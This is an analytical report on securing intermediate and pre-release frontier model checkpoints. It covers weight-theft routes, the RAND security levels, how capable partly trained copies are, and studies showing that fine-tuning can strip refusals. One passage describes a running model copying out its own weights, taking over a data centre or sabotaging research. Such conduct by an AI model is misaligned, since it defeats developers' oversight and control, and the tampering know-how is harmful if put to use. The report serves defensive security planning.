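# How much protection intermediate and pre-release checkpoints of frontier AI models warrant

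## What is a checkpoint, and what does protecting one involve?

A large language model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights. They start out random, and training adjusts them over weeks or months until the model can write, reason and follow instructions. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that the developer saves during this process, often together with the data that the training software needs to resume. Developers of frontier models (the most capable models of their day) save checkpoints from early in a training run, months before anyone outside the company can use the resulting model. An intermediate checkpoint is one saved before training ends. The broader term "pre-release checkpoint" covers every copy of a model that its developer has not yet released, including the version about to ship.

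These copies matter for security because whoever holds a model's weights can run the model and alter it. A report on securing model weights by the US research organisation RAND (2024) lists only two other things a thief would need. These are the computing power to run the model, at an estimated cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), and the model's architecture, which the thief might infer from the weights. By comparison, training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Unfinished copies are a security concern as well as the finished model because they come out of the same expensive run, they may lack the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and their developer may not yet have measured what they can do.

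### From the first saved copy to launch

A training run begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. Commercial developers publish little about their runs, so the most detailed accounts come from open projects. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), describes up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion of "midtraining" on more specialised data, then another 50 or 100 billion, depending on the model's size, to train the model to handle long documents. Pretraining accounts for roughly 97 per cent of these tokens, although capability does not grow in proportion to tokens. Ai2 released every intermediate checkpoint as well as the final model of each stage.

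Towards the end of a run, developers lower the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. This cooldown raises measured performance. *K2-Horizon* (2026), another open family, delays the cooldown until mid-training, when the learning rate climbs back to its pretraining peak and then falls in a straight line to a tenth of it. During mid-training, the data also shift towards long documents, reasoning and records of models carrying out tasks, and the amount of text the model can take in at once grows from about 8,000 tokens to 512,000. A copy saved just before this phase would probably score well below what it could reach with a little more training.

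The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. The model first imitates example answers, then learns from comparisons between better and worse answers, and then goes through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at tasks. Post-training also includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Developers may also keep a helpful-only model, a variant without the refusals, mainly for internal testing. Saved copies accumulate quickly. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) took a small OLMo 2 model through these stages and saved a copy every 1,000 updates in mid-training and in the imitation stage, every 500 in preference training, and every 200 steps in each round of reinforcement learning.

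By the time staff use the model for their own work and outside testers try it, the weights are usually close to final, though the developer may still train further versions in response to test results. The places where copies are stored change more than the weights do. RAND distinguishes five settings: training, research on trained models, internal deployment, public access through an interface, and installation on another organisation's machines. A model has normally passed through the first three before launch.

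Developers save checkpoints so often mainly because hardware breaks. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites Meta's figures for 54 days of training Llama 3, which had 466 interruptions. Of these, 419 were unexpected failures, or nearly eight a day. After each interruption, the run has to restart from the latest usable copy. The system described in the paper keeps recent changes in the memory of each machine and of a neighbour in the same rack. Less often, it sends full copies to remote storage, where they survive the loss of a whole rack. Each processor's share of the model goes into a separate fragment, or shard, so a thief who reached one machine's memory would get a piece of the model. The remote store holds the complete set of shards.

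Developers also have other uses for old copies after the run has moved on. Ai2 built a suite of tests to guide its decisions during the pretraining and midtraining of Olmo 3, and such tests need checkpoints to run on. The K2-Horizon developers averaged several checkpoints into one for their larger models. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues started a separate run from a saved copy to study a fault in how their model divided work among its parts (*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, 2026).

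The access people need depends on these uses. The engineers who keep the run alive need to write and reload full checkpoints. Researchers who average checkpoints or branch from them need at least the weights, as do post-training teams. Staff who use the model, outside testers and eventually customers need only its answers. In practice, access has been looser. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) remarked that some developers' weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

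### What the file holds, and how large it is

The weights make up less than half of a full training checkpoint. Most of the rest is data kept by the optimizer, the software that calculates how far to move each weight at each training step. The usual optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients, which indicate the direction to move the weight, and one of their squares. Training also tends to use two versions of the weights, a 16-bit version that makes most of the arithmetic faster and a 32-bit master copy that preserves small changes 16-bit numbers would lose.

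A 16-bit number takes 2 bytes and a 32-bit number takes 4, so the sum for each parameter (each single weight) is:

2 (16-bit weight) + 4 (32-bit master copy) + 4 (first average) + 4 (second average) = 14 bytes

For a model with one trillion parameters, the 16-bit weights take up 2 TB and the full checkpoint takes up 14 TB. Han and colleagues' figures give this total, as do those in *FastPersist* (2024), a paper on faster saving. *LLMTailor* (2026) gives the same size as a minimum, seven times that of the 16-bit model. Formats vary, however, and Tao and colleagues treat the 32-bit copy of the weights as the authoritative one. Software can recreate the 16-bit weights by rounding that copy, so a checkpoint can store just the 32-bit copy and the two averages, which take 12 bytes per parameter, or 12 TB. A checkpoint also records the run's place in the training data and its learning-rate schedule,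 which take up almost no space.

A holder can use this extra data to resume the run. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) treats the optimizer's data as indispensable for restarting training, while *LLMTailor* says training can resume without the averages, but with large spikes or noisy updates. In the OLMo 2 study, researchers outside the original run downloaded Ai2's checkpoint from the end of pretraining, including the optimizer data, and carried out the next stage with Ai2's published settings. For the later stages, they list only the previous stage's model as the starting point. So bare weights seem to be enough for fine-tuning, and the full checkpoint is worth most to someone who wants to continue pretraining where the developer left off.

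That second kind of thief would need a large cluster and a supply of training data, because the checkpoint records the run's position in the data but does not contain the data. Such a thief would probably be a rival developer or a state. The cluster would not have to match the original developer's, at least if the files resemble those of Tao and colleagues, who designed their format so that a run can resume on a different arrangement of processors.

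A checkpoint's 14 TB size does little to prevent theft, because a thief can leave the optimizer data behind and compress the weights. RAND advises developers to assume that an attacker will take only 4 bits of each weight, since models still perform decently at that precision. For one trillion parameters, that is 0.5 TB, which fits on a cheap portable drive.

### Five levels of weight security

RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights, and sorted attackers into five classes by their resources. Each of its five security levels describes the controls that would be needed to stop one class, and includes all the controls of the levels below it.

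| Level | Attacker to resist | Typical controls |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Best-effort encryption of weights; a log of who opened them; multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; hardware security keys; regular searches for stray copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | A few central stores; software interfaces that make copying hard; two-person approval of sensitive code |
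| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Physically separate storage; hardware caps on outgoing data; confidential computing, which decrypts weights only inside a protected part of the chip |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; no one alone with the system; eight independent layers of defence |

The step from SL2 to SL3 matters a good deal for checkpoints because SL2 does not cover insiders. At SL3, even authorised researchers cannot read the weight files directly. They can send data through the model and get results back, run their own code on a server that lets very little data out, or work in a sealed room. RAND suggests that at most 100 people have access through the server, 50 through the sealed room, and 20 permission to make copies. Its experts disagreed sharply about how far to restrict access. Some held that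 weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

The size of a checkpoint matters when a developer caps outgoing data. The report gives the example of a server limited to 400 KB an hour. At that rate, the 0.5 TB 4-bit copy would take over 140 years to leave. If the developer instead sets the cap as a percentage of the files it stores, a cap based on the 14 TB checkpoint lets out 28 times as much data as one based on the 4-bit copy, the copy a thief wants. A cap on outgoing data also cannot sit between the training machines and their checkpoint store, because every full save sends terabytes across. The store therefore has to be inside the protected boundary, which at SL4 can enclose a whole data centre.

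In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet attainable and expected that reaching it would require help from the national security community. Thiergart, who co-leads a cross-industry task force on SL5, guessed in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that the most advanced were perhaps doing some SL4 work. This was a personal estimate, and it is now well over a year old.

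The scale defines its levels the same way for weights in training as for finished ones. Training is one of the five settings in which weights need protection, and no level has weaker requirements for an incomplete run. The methods of protection do differ. SL3 allows a separate central copy for training and includes an interface suited to reinforcement learning. At SL5, RAND expects training to take place on a completely isolated network. It expects finished models in everyday use to run inside tamper-proof devices that cannot release the weights, though no such devices existed when the report came out.

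The RAND report lists poorly guarded extra copies among the ways around a good security system, and its examples include training checkpoints left over after a run. The SL2 controls therefore apply to every copy on the developer's network, including untracked ones. The scale does not specify which level a given checkpoint should have. The report sets aside models whose weights are not critical to secure, and mentions that in future a developer might choose measures according to each model's assessed risk, or apply them by default to potentially risky models that have not yet been assessed. A frontier model in the middle of training fits that last description fairly well, but the report does not discuss this case.

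### Theft, misuse and the model's own actions

A pre-release model poses three distinct dangers: outsiders may steal the weights, insiders may misuse the model, and the model itself may act harmfully while it runs. Weight security protects the file that holds the weights, but the model could also cause harm without anyone stealing that file.

Weight security is the main defence against outside thieves. Safeguards, which stop users from getting harmful assistance from a model, are of little help. They include trained refusals, input and output filters, and account monitoring. The filters and monitoring run on the developer's servers, so they don't apply to a stolen copy. The refusals are trained into the weights, but as Thiergart points out, a thief can remove a model's safety training.

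Weight security addresses only part of the insider threat. The SL3 controls hinder an employee who wants to sell the weights, but one who wants help with a cyberattack may have no reason to copy them if the job includes permission to query a helpful-only model. RAND places the misuse of legitimate interfaces outside its scope, though it includes one relevant SL3 control, under which no separate interface to a sufficiently capable model should be exempt from the usual monitoring and limits. To address other misuse by insiders with legitimate access, the developer needs safeguards that apply to its own staff.

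The third danger calls for containment, meaning limits on what a running model can reach or change. Thiergart argues that developers should treat their models as a new type of insider threat, one that may seek control of resources it was never meant to have. She wants containment strong enough that a model cannot immediately copy itself out or take over the data centre. She also thinks that no containment would hold a superintelligent system indefinitely, and that its value is therefore in gaining time. Containment overlaps somewhat with weight security, since a cap on outgoing data slows both a human thief and a model trying to copy out its own weights. But a model with access to tools could alter code, sabotage research or break into other systems without moving its weights, and encrypted storage does not prevent that.

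The three dangers also begin at different times. Theft is possible from the first saved copy. Misuse by staff becomes a practical worry once a copy is capable enough to help, and gets easier once it follows instructions. The model can take harmful actions only when someone runs it with access to tools, which can happen during reinforcement learning and often happens in internal use. All three dangers begin before launch, so a developer who waits until launch to add protection is exposed to each of them for part of the run.

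Nearly everyone would protect frontier checkpoints to some degree, but people disagree about how strong the protection should be and how early it should start. Some argue that a developer should secure a training run from the beginning at the level it expects the finished model to need, because a stolen copy cannot be recalled, the developer may discover a dangerous ability only after many copies of the model exist, and some of the stronger controls take years to build. Others argue that protection should rise with measured capability, because many checkpoints are weaker than models already on the market and strict controls most burden the researchers who handle weights every day. RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 controls that were expected to greatly reduce productivity and collaboration. The right approach depends largely on whether a developer can recognise a dangerous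 model while it is still in training, and on how much the strongest security slows a run when it applies from the first day.

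## How capable is a partly trained model?

Measured by loss, the usual measure of progress, a model does most of its learning early in pretraining. Loss tracks how badly the model predicts the next token. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 is equivalent to guessing among about 7.4 (e²) equally likely tokens. Loss drops steeply at first because the earliest patterns a model learns, such as common words and basic grammar, help with nearly every prediction. Later patterns are rarer, such as an obscure fact or a step in a technical argument, and improve only the few predictions that depend on them.

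*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), a DeepMind paper, introduced a formula for this pattern. It is usually called the Chinchilla scaling law, after the model that the team trained to test its findings:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The first term is the loss that would remain however large the model and its dataset became. The second is the penalty for a limited number of parameters, and the third the penalty for limited data. N stays the same throughout a run, so only the third term shrinks. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which makes the second term 0.08 and gives these values along the way:

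| Share of the run | Tokens processed | Data term | Loss | Equally likely tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14 billion | 0.59 | 2.37 | 10.7 |
| 10% | 140 billion | 0.31 | 2.08 | 8.0 |
| 50% | 700 billion | 0.20 | 1.97 | 7.2 |
| 100% | 1.4 trillion | 0.16 | 1.94 | 6.9 |

The last nine-tenths of the training run lower the loss by 0.15, and the second half accounts for less than 0.04 of that. Training on another billion tokens lowers the loss 19 times as much one-tenth of the way through the run as it does at the end.

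These figures are only an illustration, since later work has revised the fit. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, found the formula inconsistent with the 2022 paper's own alternative methods, and *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) found that rounding in the published coefficients biases predictions significantly. The DeepMind team also worked with models of up to about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, so the example above is already an extrapolation, and current runs go even further beyond that range. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reports in *Open-weight models* that recent models with published weights have trained on 20 times more data per parameter than the Chinchilla ratio. At that level, a 70-billion-parameter model would train on 28 trillion tokens, and the formula would put the halfway copy's loss only 0.015 above the finished model's.

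### How far behind a half-finished run is

A gap of a few hundredths in loss is hard to interpret, so it helps to convert it into time. The computing power (compute) that pretraining uses is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens. A run that has processed a fraction f of its tokens has therefore used a fraction f of its compute. If the compute behind frontier models grows by a factor g each year, the copy trails the finished model by

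months behind = 12 × ln(1/f) / ln(g)

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth in training compute at fivefold a year since 2020. A half-finished run is then about 5 months behind, meaning that it has used as much compute as a finished frontier model from 5 months earlier. Better algorithms also let developers get more out of each unit of compute. If we roughly assume that this adds a further factor of three a year, g rises to 15 and the lag falls to about 3 months. A run that is one-tenth finished would be 17 months behind based on compute growth alone, or 10 months behind with better algorithms included.

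The natural comparison is with open-weight models, which anyone can download. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that since January the best of these had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. So when a frontier model comes out, a stolen checkpoint from halfway through its pretraining might be about as useful as the best open-weight model. On the same assumptions, a checkpoint passes the open-weight level between 41 and 58 per cent of the way through the run.

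That comparison holds only on release day, but a theft could happen months earlier. Suppose the halfway point falls four months before release. At that point, the best open-weight models match the closed frontier from eight months before release, while the stolen copy corresponds to the frontier three to five months before release. The thief is therefore three to five months ahead of anything freely available, minus the time needed to turn the copy into a usable model.

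Several of the assumptions could fail. Uncertainty about compute growth matters least. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval is fourfold to sixfold, which gives a compute-only lag of 6.0 to 4.6 months. The algorithmic factor is less certain because progress comes in jumps. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that adopting Chinchilla's balance of model size and data was by itself equivalent to using 1.75 to 4 times as much compute, depending on model scale.

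The open-weight lag also depends on how it is measured. Epoch found an average gap of 8 points on its index, or nearly seven months of progress at the 14 points a year it reports for the frontier. Epoch likens the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public with private benchmarks and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that outside hosting services may run open models badly, which would inflate the gap on private benchmarks. The newsletter Interconnects objects that Epoch's index tests coding with a simple set-up, while developers train their models to work inside much richer tools.

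The lag seems to be longer for cyberattacks, one of the main reasons to worry about theft. Epoch estimated it at six to seven months in October 2026, when the best open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the earlier GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 "still significantly less capable" in this field than the strongest closed American models. If the lag is seven months, a model in training would pass the level of the best open-weight model between 21 and 39 per cent of the way through its run.

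A checkpoint that is only as capable as open-weight models can still be dangerous. Epoch also reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes that were published but not yet shipped to users into working exploits for roughly $1,000 each. But attackers can already do this without stealing anything, so the theft of a checkpoint at this level adds little to the danger.

The weakest assumption is that a checkpoint with half the compute is comparable to a finished model with half the compute. The open-weight models in Epoch's figures have completed training, including the cooldown and post-training. A checkpoint from the middle of pretraining has had neither, which lowers its scores.

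### Why a raw score understates a checkpoint

*EvoLM* (2025) isolated part of this effect by comparing models trained from start to finish on 20 billion and 40 billion tokens with copies saved at the same token counts during a 160-billion-token run. The saved copies did consistently worse on general tasks and mathematical reasoning. Both groups had trained on the same amount of text, but only the shorter runs had completed their learning-rate schedules.

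At a high learning rate, the weights keep jumping around a good solution without settling into it. Lowering the rate late in training (a cooldown) shrinks the jumps. Averaging the weights of several neighbouring checkpoints has a similar effect, since many of the jumps cancel out. *ScheduleFree+* (2026) describes averaging as an alternative to a cooldown, and *WSM* (2025) works out which weighted average approximates a given cooldown.

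*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia's report on a model with 120 billion parameters, has the clearest figures from a large open run. After a short warm-up, Nvidia held the learning rate constant until 20 trillion tokens, then lowered it a hundredfold over the last 5 trillion. It saved a copy of the model every 25 billion tokens and averaged the copies from the most recent 125, 250 or 500 billion tokens. During the constant phase, the best of the three averages beat the latest single copy by 2 to 4 points across 12 benchmarks. This advantage shrank as the learning rate fell and had mostly disappeared by the end.

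*Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (ByteDance, 2025) reports larger gains on some tasks. Averaging checkpoints raised a 100-billion-parameter model's score on HumanEval, a test of short Python programs, from 54.3 to 61.6. ByteDance also split a smaller training run in two at 1.4 trillion tokens and trained both branches for another 250 billion, one with a cooldown and the other at a constant learning rate. Averaged checkpoints from the constant-rate branch scored well above the cooled-down model early on and about the same later.

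ByteDance found that averaging checkpoints could make a model worse around 200 billion tokens into training, when the weights were still changing quickly and checkpoints saved far apart differed too much. On a smaller Nemotron model, Nvidia's averages beat cooldowns of about 500 billion tokens, but not cooldowns of 1 trillion or more.

A thief could average checkpoints with no training data and almost no compute, but would need several of them. ByteDance usually averaged ten, and found that averaging three scored nearly a point lower than averaging fifteen. A store that holds a series of recent checkpoints is therefore worth more to a thief than any single file in it, which gives developers a reason not to keep old checkpoints alongside new ones.

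The data used at the end of a run also matter, seemingly a great deal in one open model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), Ai2's report on the predecessor of Olmo 3, says that a specialised mix of late-stage data significantly improved results on many benchmarks. Ai2 published thousands of checkpoints from these runs, and *How2Everything* (2026) scored some of them on writing step-by-step instructions for practical tasks. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 7.66 at 40 per cent of pretraining, 8.39 at 60 per cent and 10.43 at the end. Its score rose to 22.29 after midtraining, which combines the cooldown with the specialised data, and to 27.36 after post-training.

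Measured this way, the halfway copy has less than a third of the finished model's ability, despite the small gap in loss that the Chinchilla formula would suggest. The largest improvement came from midtraining, one of the shortest stages. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which uses the same checkpoints, reports that a midtraining branch used 50 billion tokens after 3,896 billion of pretraining, or little more than 1 per cent extra. Someone with the checkpoint from the end of pretraining could therefore double its score with a short training run, if they had suitable data.

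### What further training brings out of an early copy

The lack of instruction training lowers scores in a different way, because a base model may not give an answer it is capable of giving. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model does on a plain test and what it can do with prompting, tools or further training. Testers narrow this gap, but don't close it, by putting worked examples in the prompt.

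*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) tested how much reinforcement learning could improve a partly trained model. The team pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, saved copies throughout, and applied reinforcement learning directly to each. The copy saved after 4 billion tokens, when given eight worked examples in its prompt, solved about 2 per cent of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions. Reinforcement learning raised that to about 18 per cent. By 10 billion tokens, a fifth of the way through pretraining, reinforcement learning alone worked as well as the standard sequence of imitation training followed by reinforcement learning.

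There are good reasons not to apply those numbers to a frontier run. A fifth of the pretraining text was high-quality maths, which developers often save for the end. The 18 per cent also excludes some attempts on the earliest copies that failed altogether. The gains were weaker on harder, competition-style problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of maths and reasoning text made reinforcement learning more effective on those problems, but increasing the model to 4 billion parameters did not. Early copies are therefore more capable than their scores show, but mainly in subjects their training data have already covered well.

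Later checkpoints remain better starting points for further training. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) took 14 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model, saved after between 10 and 200 billion tokens of pretraining. They gave each a 5-billion-token cooldown, then the same imitation training and reinforcement learning on maths. Checkpoints with lower pretraining loss did better at the end, and those with more pretraining also improved faster. The same held in the team's main experiments, on small models trained to play chess, where reinforcement learning gave limited gains when it started from weakly pretrained checkpoints. A thief who takes an early checkpoint therefore starts with a weaker model and improves it more slowly.

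However, *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) argues that very long pretraining can make a model less responsive to later training. If this applies to frontier models, a somewhat earlier copy could occasionally be better to build on. Neither Bansal's nor Shen's experiments showed an earlier copy to be better, though their runs were far shorter.

### How much of a model's ability comes from reinforcement learning

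The strongest reason to worry less about pretraining checkpoints is that developers now build much of a model's ability after pretraining. Epoch's index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length before answering. Models without such reasoning have improved by only 6 points a year. Over two years, that difference adds up to 16 points, twice the average gap between open and closed models. This figure is a rough guide at best, because non-reasoning models also go through post-training and developers have put most of their recent effort into reasoning models. Still, it suggests that a base model from a current run could be further behind its finished version than the compute comparison implies.

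How far a partly trained model lags behind the finished one depends partly on whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or brings out ones that the base model already has. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) tested this by mixing the outputs of two versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The base version wrote the answer, but at a small fraction of positions the researchers substituted the token that the reinforcement-trained version would have chosen. This was enough to match or exceed the trained version's accuracy. Replacing a similarly small fraction of the trained version's tokens with the base version's choices lowered its accuracy to the base level. A more heavily trained version required more substitutions. The base model could therefore have written most of what the trained model writes, but it goes wrong at the few tokens that determine the result, and a thief can't correct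 those without the trained version.

Repeated attempts can partly make up for this. Nvidia gave the Nemotron base model 32 tries at each problem from AIME 2024, a hard American school maths competition, and it solved 53 per cent of the problems at least once. In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, reinforcement learning made the first answer right more often, but for the larger models it barely changed the chance of at least one success in 16 tries. This matters for misuse because attackers can easily check the output on some harmful tasks. For example, they can generate many exploits, run them on a test machine and keep one that works. Repeated sampling helps less with a recipe for a pathogen, because faults in it are much harder to detect.

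Reinforcement learning can do more than make a model more consistent. On the hardest chess puzzles, it raised the probability of some correct moves that the earlier model had given less than a 5 per cent chance. Bansal and colleagues also found that it raised the success rate over 32 tries when they applied it directly to base checkpoints. In their experiments, the narrowing effect appeared only when imitation training came first.

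Unlike answering a maths question, carrying out a long cyberattack takes hundreds of steps with tools, recovery from errors, and a sense of when to change course. If each step depends on the last, a model that often goes wrong at critical points will almost never reach the end, however many times it tries. Nvidia aimed much of Nemotron's post-training at this kind of work and reports substantial gains over its previous model in software engineering and in the use of command lines and other tools. The case for a large gap between base and finished models is therefore strongest for the abilities that now cause most concern, but none of the experiments on early checkpoints tested such tasks.

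### What a thief would have to supply

A thief who takes a pretraining checkpoint has to finish training it. The first step is the cooldown, or averaging several copies of the model instead. OLMo 2's midtraining branch used about 1.3 per cent as many tokens as its pretraining, and Nemotron's cooldown used 20 per cent as many. If cost is proportional to tokens, these steps would cost roughly $1.3 million and $20 million for a model whose pretraining cost $100 million.

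Reinforcement learning costs more, and frontier developers rarely say how much. The best published figures come from the chess models. Shen and colleagues estimated that the optimal share of compute for reinforcement learning was about 20 per cent at 50 million parameters and 28 per cent at 680 million. Those shares would add between $25 million and $39 million to the same $100 million run. The real figure for a frontier model could be well outside that range. The optimal share grew with the total budget in these experiments, which suggests a higher figure, but training on a game with an 81-token vocabulary is very different from general-purpose training. Even at this scale, 2,000 steps on a 50-million-parameter model took about 160 hours on one Nvidia H200 chip.

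Data and methods are easier to get than compute. Nvidia has published Nemotron's training recipe, a collection of its reinforcement learning environments (automatically scored tasks on which the model practises), example answers for imitation training, and a model for judging responses. Ai2 has released its post-training code, and *Olmo 3* includes a recipe for reinforcement learning that starts directly from a base model. Nvidia used open-weight models to generate much of its specialised pretraining data, including about 15 million Python problems with solutions, and a thief could do the same. But published environments are probably not as good as frontier developers' private ones, so a thief who relies on them may end up with a weaker model than the developer later releases.

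Organisations regularly finish models that others have pretrained. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) specialised Qwen 2.5-72B-Base, a base model published by Alibaba, for repairing software. The developers first continued training on relevant text, and performance rose steadily as they used more of it. They then used reinforcement learning on problems from two public collections, taking 1,024 problems at a time with ten attempts at each. A thief who wanted a model for one purpose could do the same with a stolen checkpoint, without paying to make it good at everything else. If the checkpoint came from before safety training, the thief would also have no refusals to remove.

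The engineering may be the hardest part to improvise. Nvidia ran reinforcement learning across 21 environments on thousands of GPUs, and had to make its systems substantially more resilient to keep long tasks running. A criminal group with a stolen pretraining checkpoint could average some copies and fine-tune the result on public data, but would probably get something close to the open-weight models it could have downloaded. A rival developer or a state with its own cluster could complete the remaining stages properly, saving months of work and most of the cost of pretraining. This difference largely disappears for a checkpoint from late in reinforcement learning, because the developer has already paid for the expensive part and the copy is ready to use.

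## Does missing safety training make a checkpoint more dangerous to lose?

A released model will usually refuse to help make a pathogen more contagious. Most checkpoints predate the training that teaches this refusal, and developers deliberately skip it for helpful-only models. Losing one of these copies therefore seems worse than losing the released model, which would be a reason for a developer to guard them more closely.

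The usual reply is that a stolen release version soon loses its safeguards too, because the filters stay with the developer and the thief can remove the refusals. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that people have already altered thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. According to a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of frontier developers, trained refusals are fragile because current safety training changes a model's surface behaviour but not its underlying abilities. Training on a few dozen harmful examples is sometimes enough to undo that safety training. If that is right, a thief can make a stolen release version nearly equivalent to one without safeguards for the price of a short training run.

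### How much a thief gains from a copy without refusals

The widest test of this reply is *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which altered 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters in nine ways each. It scored their answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how far the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. An alteration counted only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning. Every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one alteration, and models of 7 to 8 billion parameters without special defences reached 0.86 to 0.90.

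When the team dropped the condition about keeping ability, one model's exam accuracy fell from 59 to 18 per cent. A model that damaged may agree to everything and still be of little use to an attacker. But the main results show that a thief can make a model compliant without doing that much damage.

Some of the 21 models came in both a base version and a post-trained version, and comparing the two is close to comparing a stolen checkpoint with a stolen release. With Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the post-trained versions were slightly less harmful after malicious alteration. At 4 billion parameters, harmfulness peaked at 0.85 for the post-trained version and 0.89 for the base version, and averaged 0.76 and 0.84 over all malicious alterations. With Meta's Llama 3 models, the post-trained versions usually ended up more harmful than the base versions, apparently because they wrote better answers,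 though the difference was slight at 3 and 8 billion parameters. So a thief gains little by stealing a checkpoint without refusal training, and may sometimes do better with the finished model.

In smaller trials on models of 32 and 70 billion parameters, Hossain and colleagues reached scores of 0.86 to 0.93, similar to or higher than those for the 8-billion-parameter models. Refusals did not appear to become harder to remove as models grew, but frontier models are much larger than any tested here.

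OpenAI ran a deeper test on a single model, gpt-oss-120b, before releasing its weights in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) examined how dangerous a capable attacker could make the model. They assumed an attacker who could not build such a model from scratch but had technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars. That description also fits a thief who has stolen a nearly finished model. The team worked from a near-final checkpoint rather than the release version.

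The researchers used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods, first to remove the refusals and then to raise the model's ability in biology and cybersecurity. The refusal rate for unsafe requests fell to nearly 0 per cent, and the model kept its general ability on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The before-and-after comparison is clearest on a test of long written answers about biological threats, where the released model scored about zero because it refused every question, while the altered model scored above the human expert baseline of roughly 20 per cent.

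On average, however, the altered model stayed below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The altered model did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model had not reached High in either field.

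The extra training barely helped in cybersecurity because the original model had never refused the tests, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as giving up too early or mishandling tools. Neither version completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The tests resemble legitimate security practice, so they do not show how the released model would respond to a request for a real attack. They do suggest that refusals are a poor way to separate harmful tasks from harmless ones in cybersecurity, where the two look alike.

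METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the study's methods under a non-disclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, nine of which OpenAI said it had adopted. METR was still concerned that OpenAI had not published its criteria for rating a model High, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion. The review did not cover attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. The study therefore estimates what a well-funded group could do, but not what a state or a rival developer could.

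The study's finding about refusals probably applies to newer models, since it did not depend on gpt-oss being weak. The ceiling on capability does not apply to them, because it comes from a 2025 model and someone who steals a current frontier checkpoint would start from a much higher level.

### Can training make safeguards hard to remove?

The case for treating the two stolen copies as equally dangerous would weaken if developers could make refusals survive tampering. Researchers have tried many methods and often report that their own defences withstood thousands of harmful training examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other teams did the testing, the best defences failed much sooner, after several hundred training steps.

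Hossain and colleagues similarly found that none of the seven defences they applied to three models robustly withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's ability. Among separately published models with built-in defences, one called TAR lowered the worst-case harmfulness score by 0.12. But it scored 0.18 on the knowledge exam, against about 0.45 for the undefended model, a drop few developers would accept in a model they sell.

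Even a defence that worked would do little to protect most checkpoints, because developers generally apply these methods after pretraining and the earlier copies would lack them. A thief who could choose among the files would take one saved before the developer applied the defence.

Filtering the pretraining data avoids this problem. The developer removes documents on a dangerous subject before training starts, so neither the final model nor any checkpoint saved along the way learns from them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models this way. They used a list of keywords to flag documents that might bear on biological weapons, and in one version of the pipeline they then used a small classifier to select which of those to drop. The stricter filter removed 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents. The filtered models learned much less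 about the subject and did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated tests.

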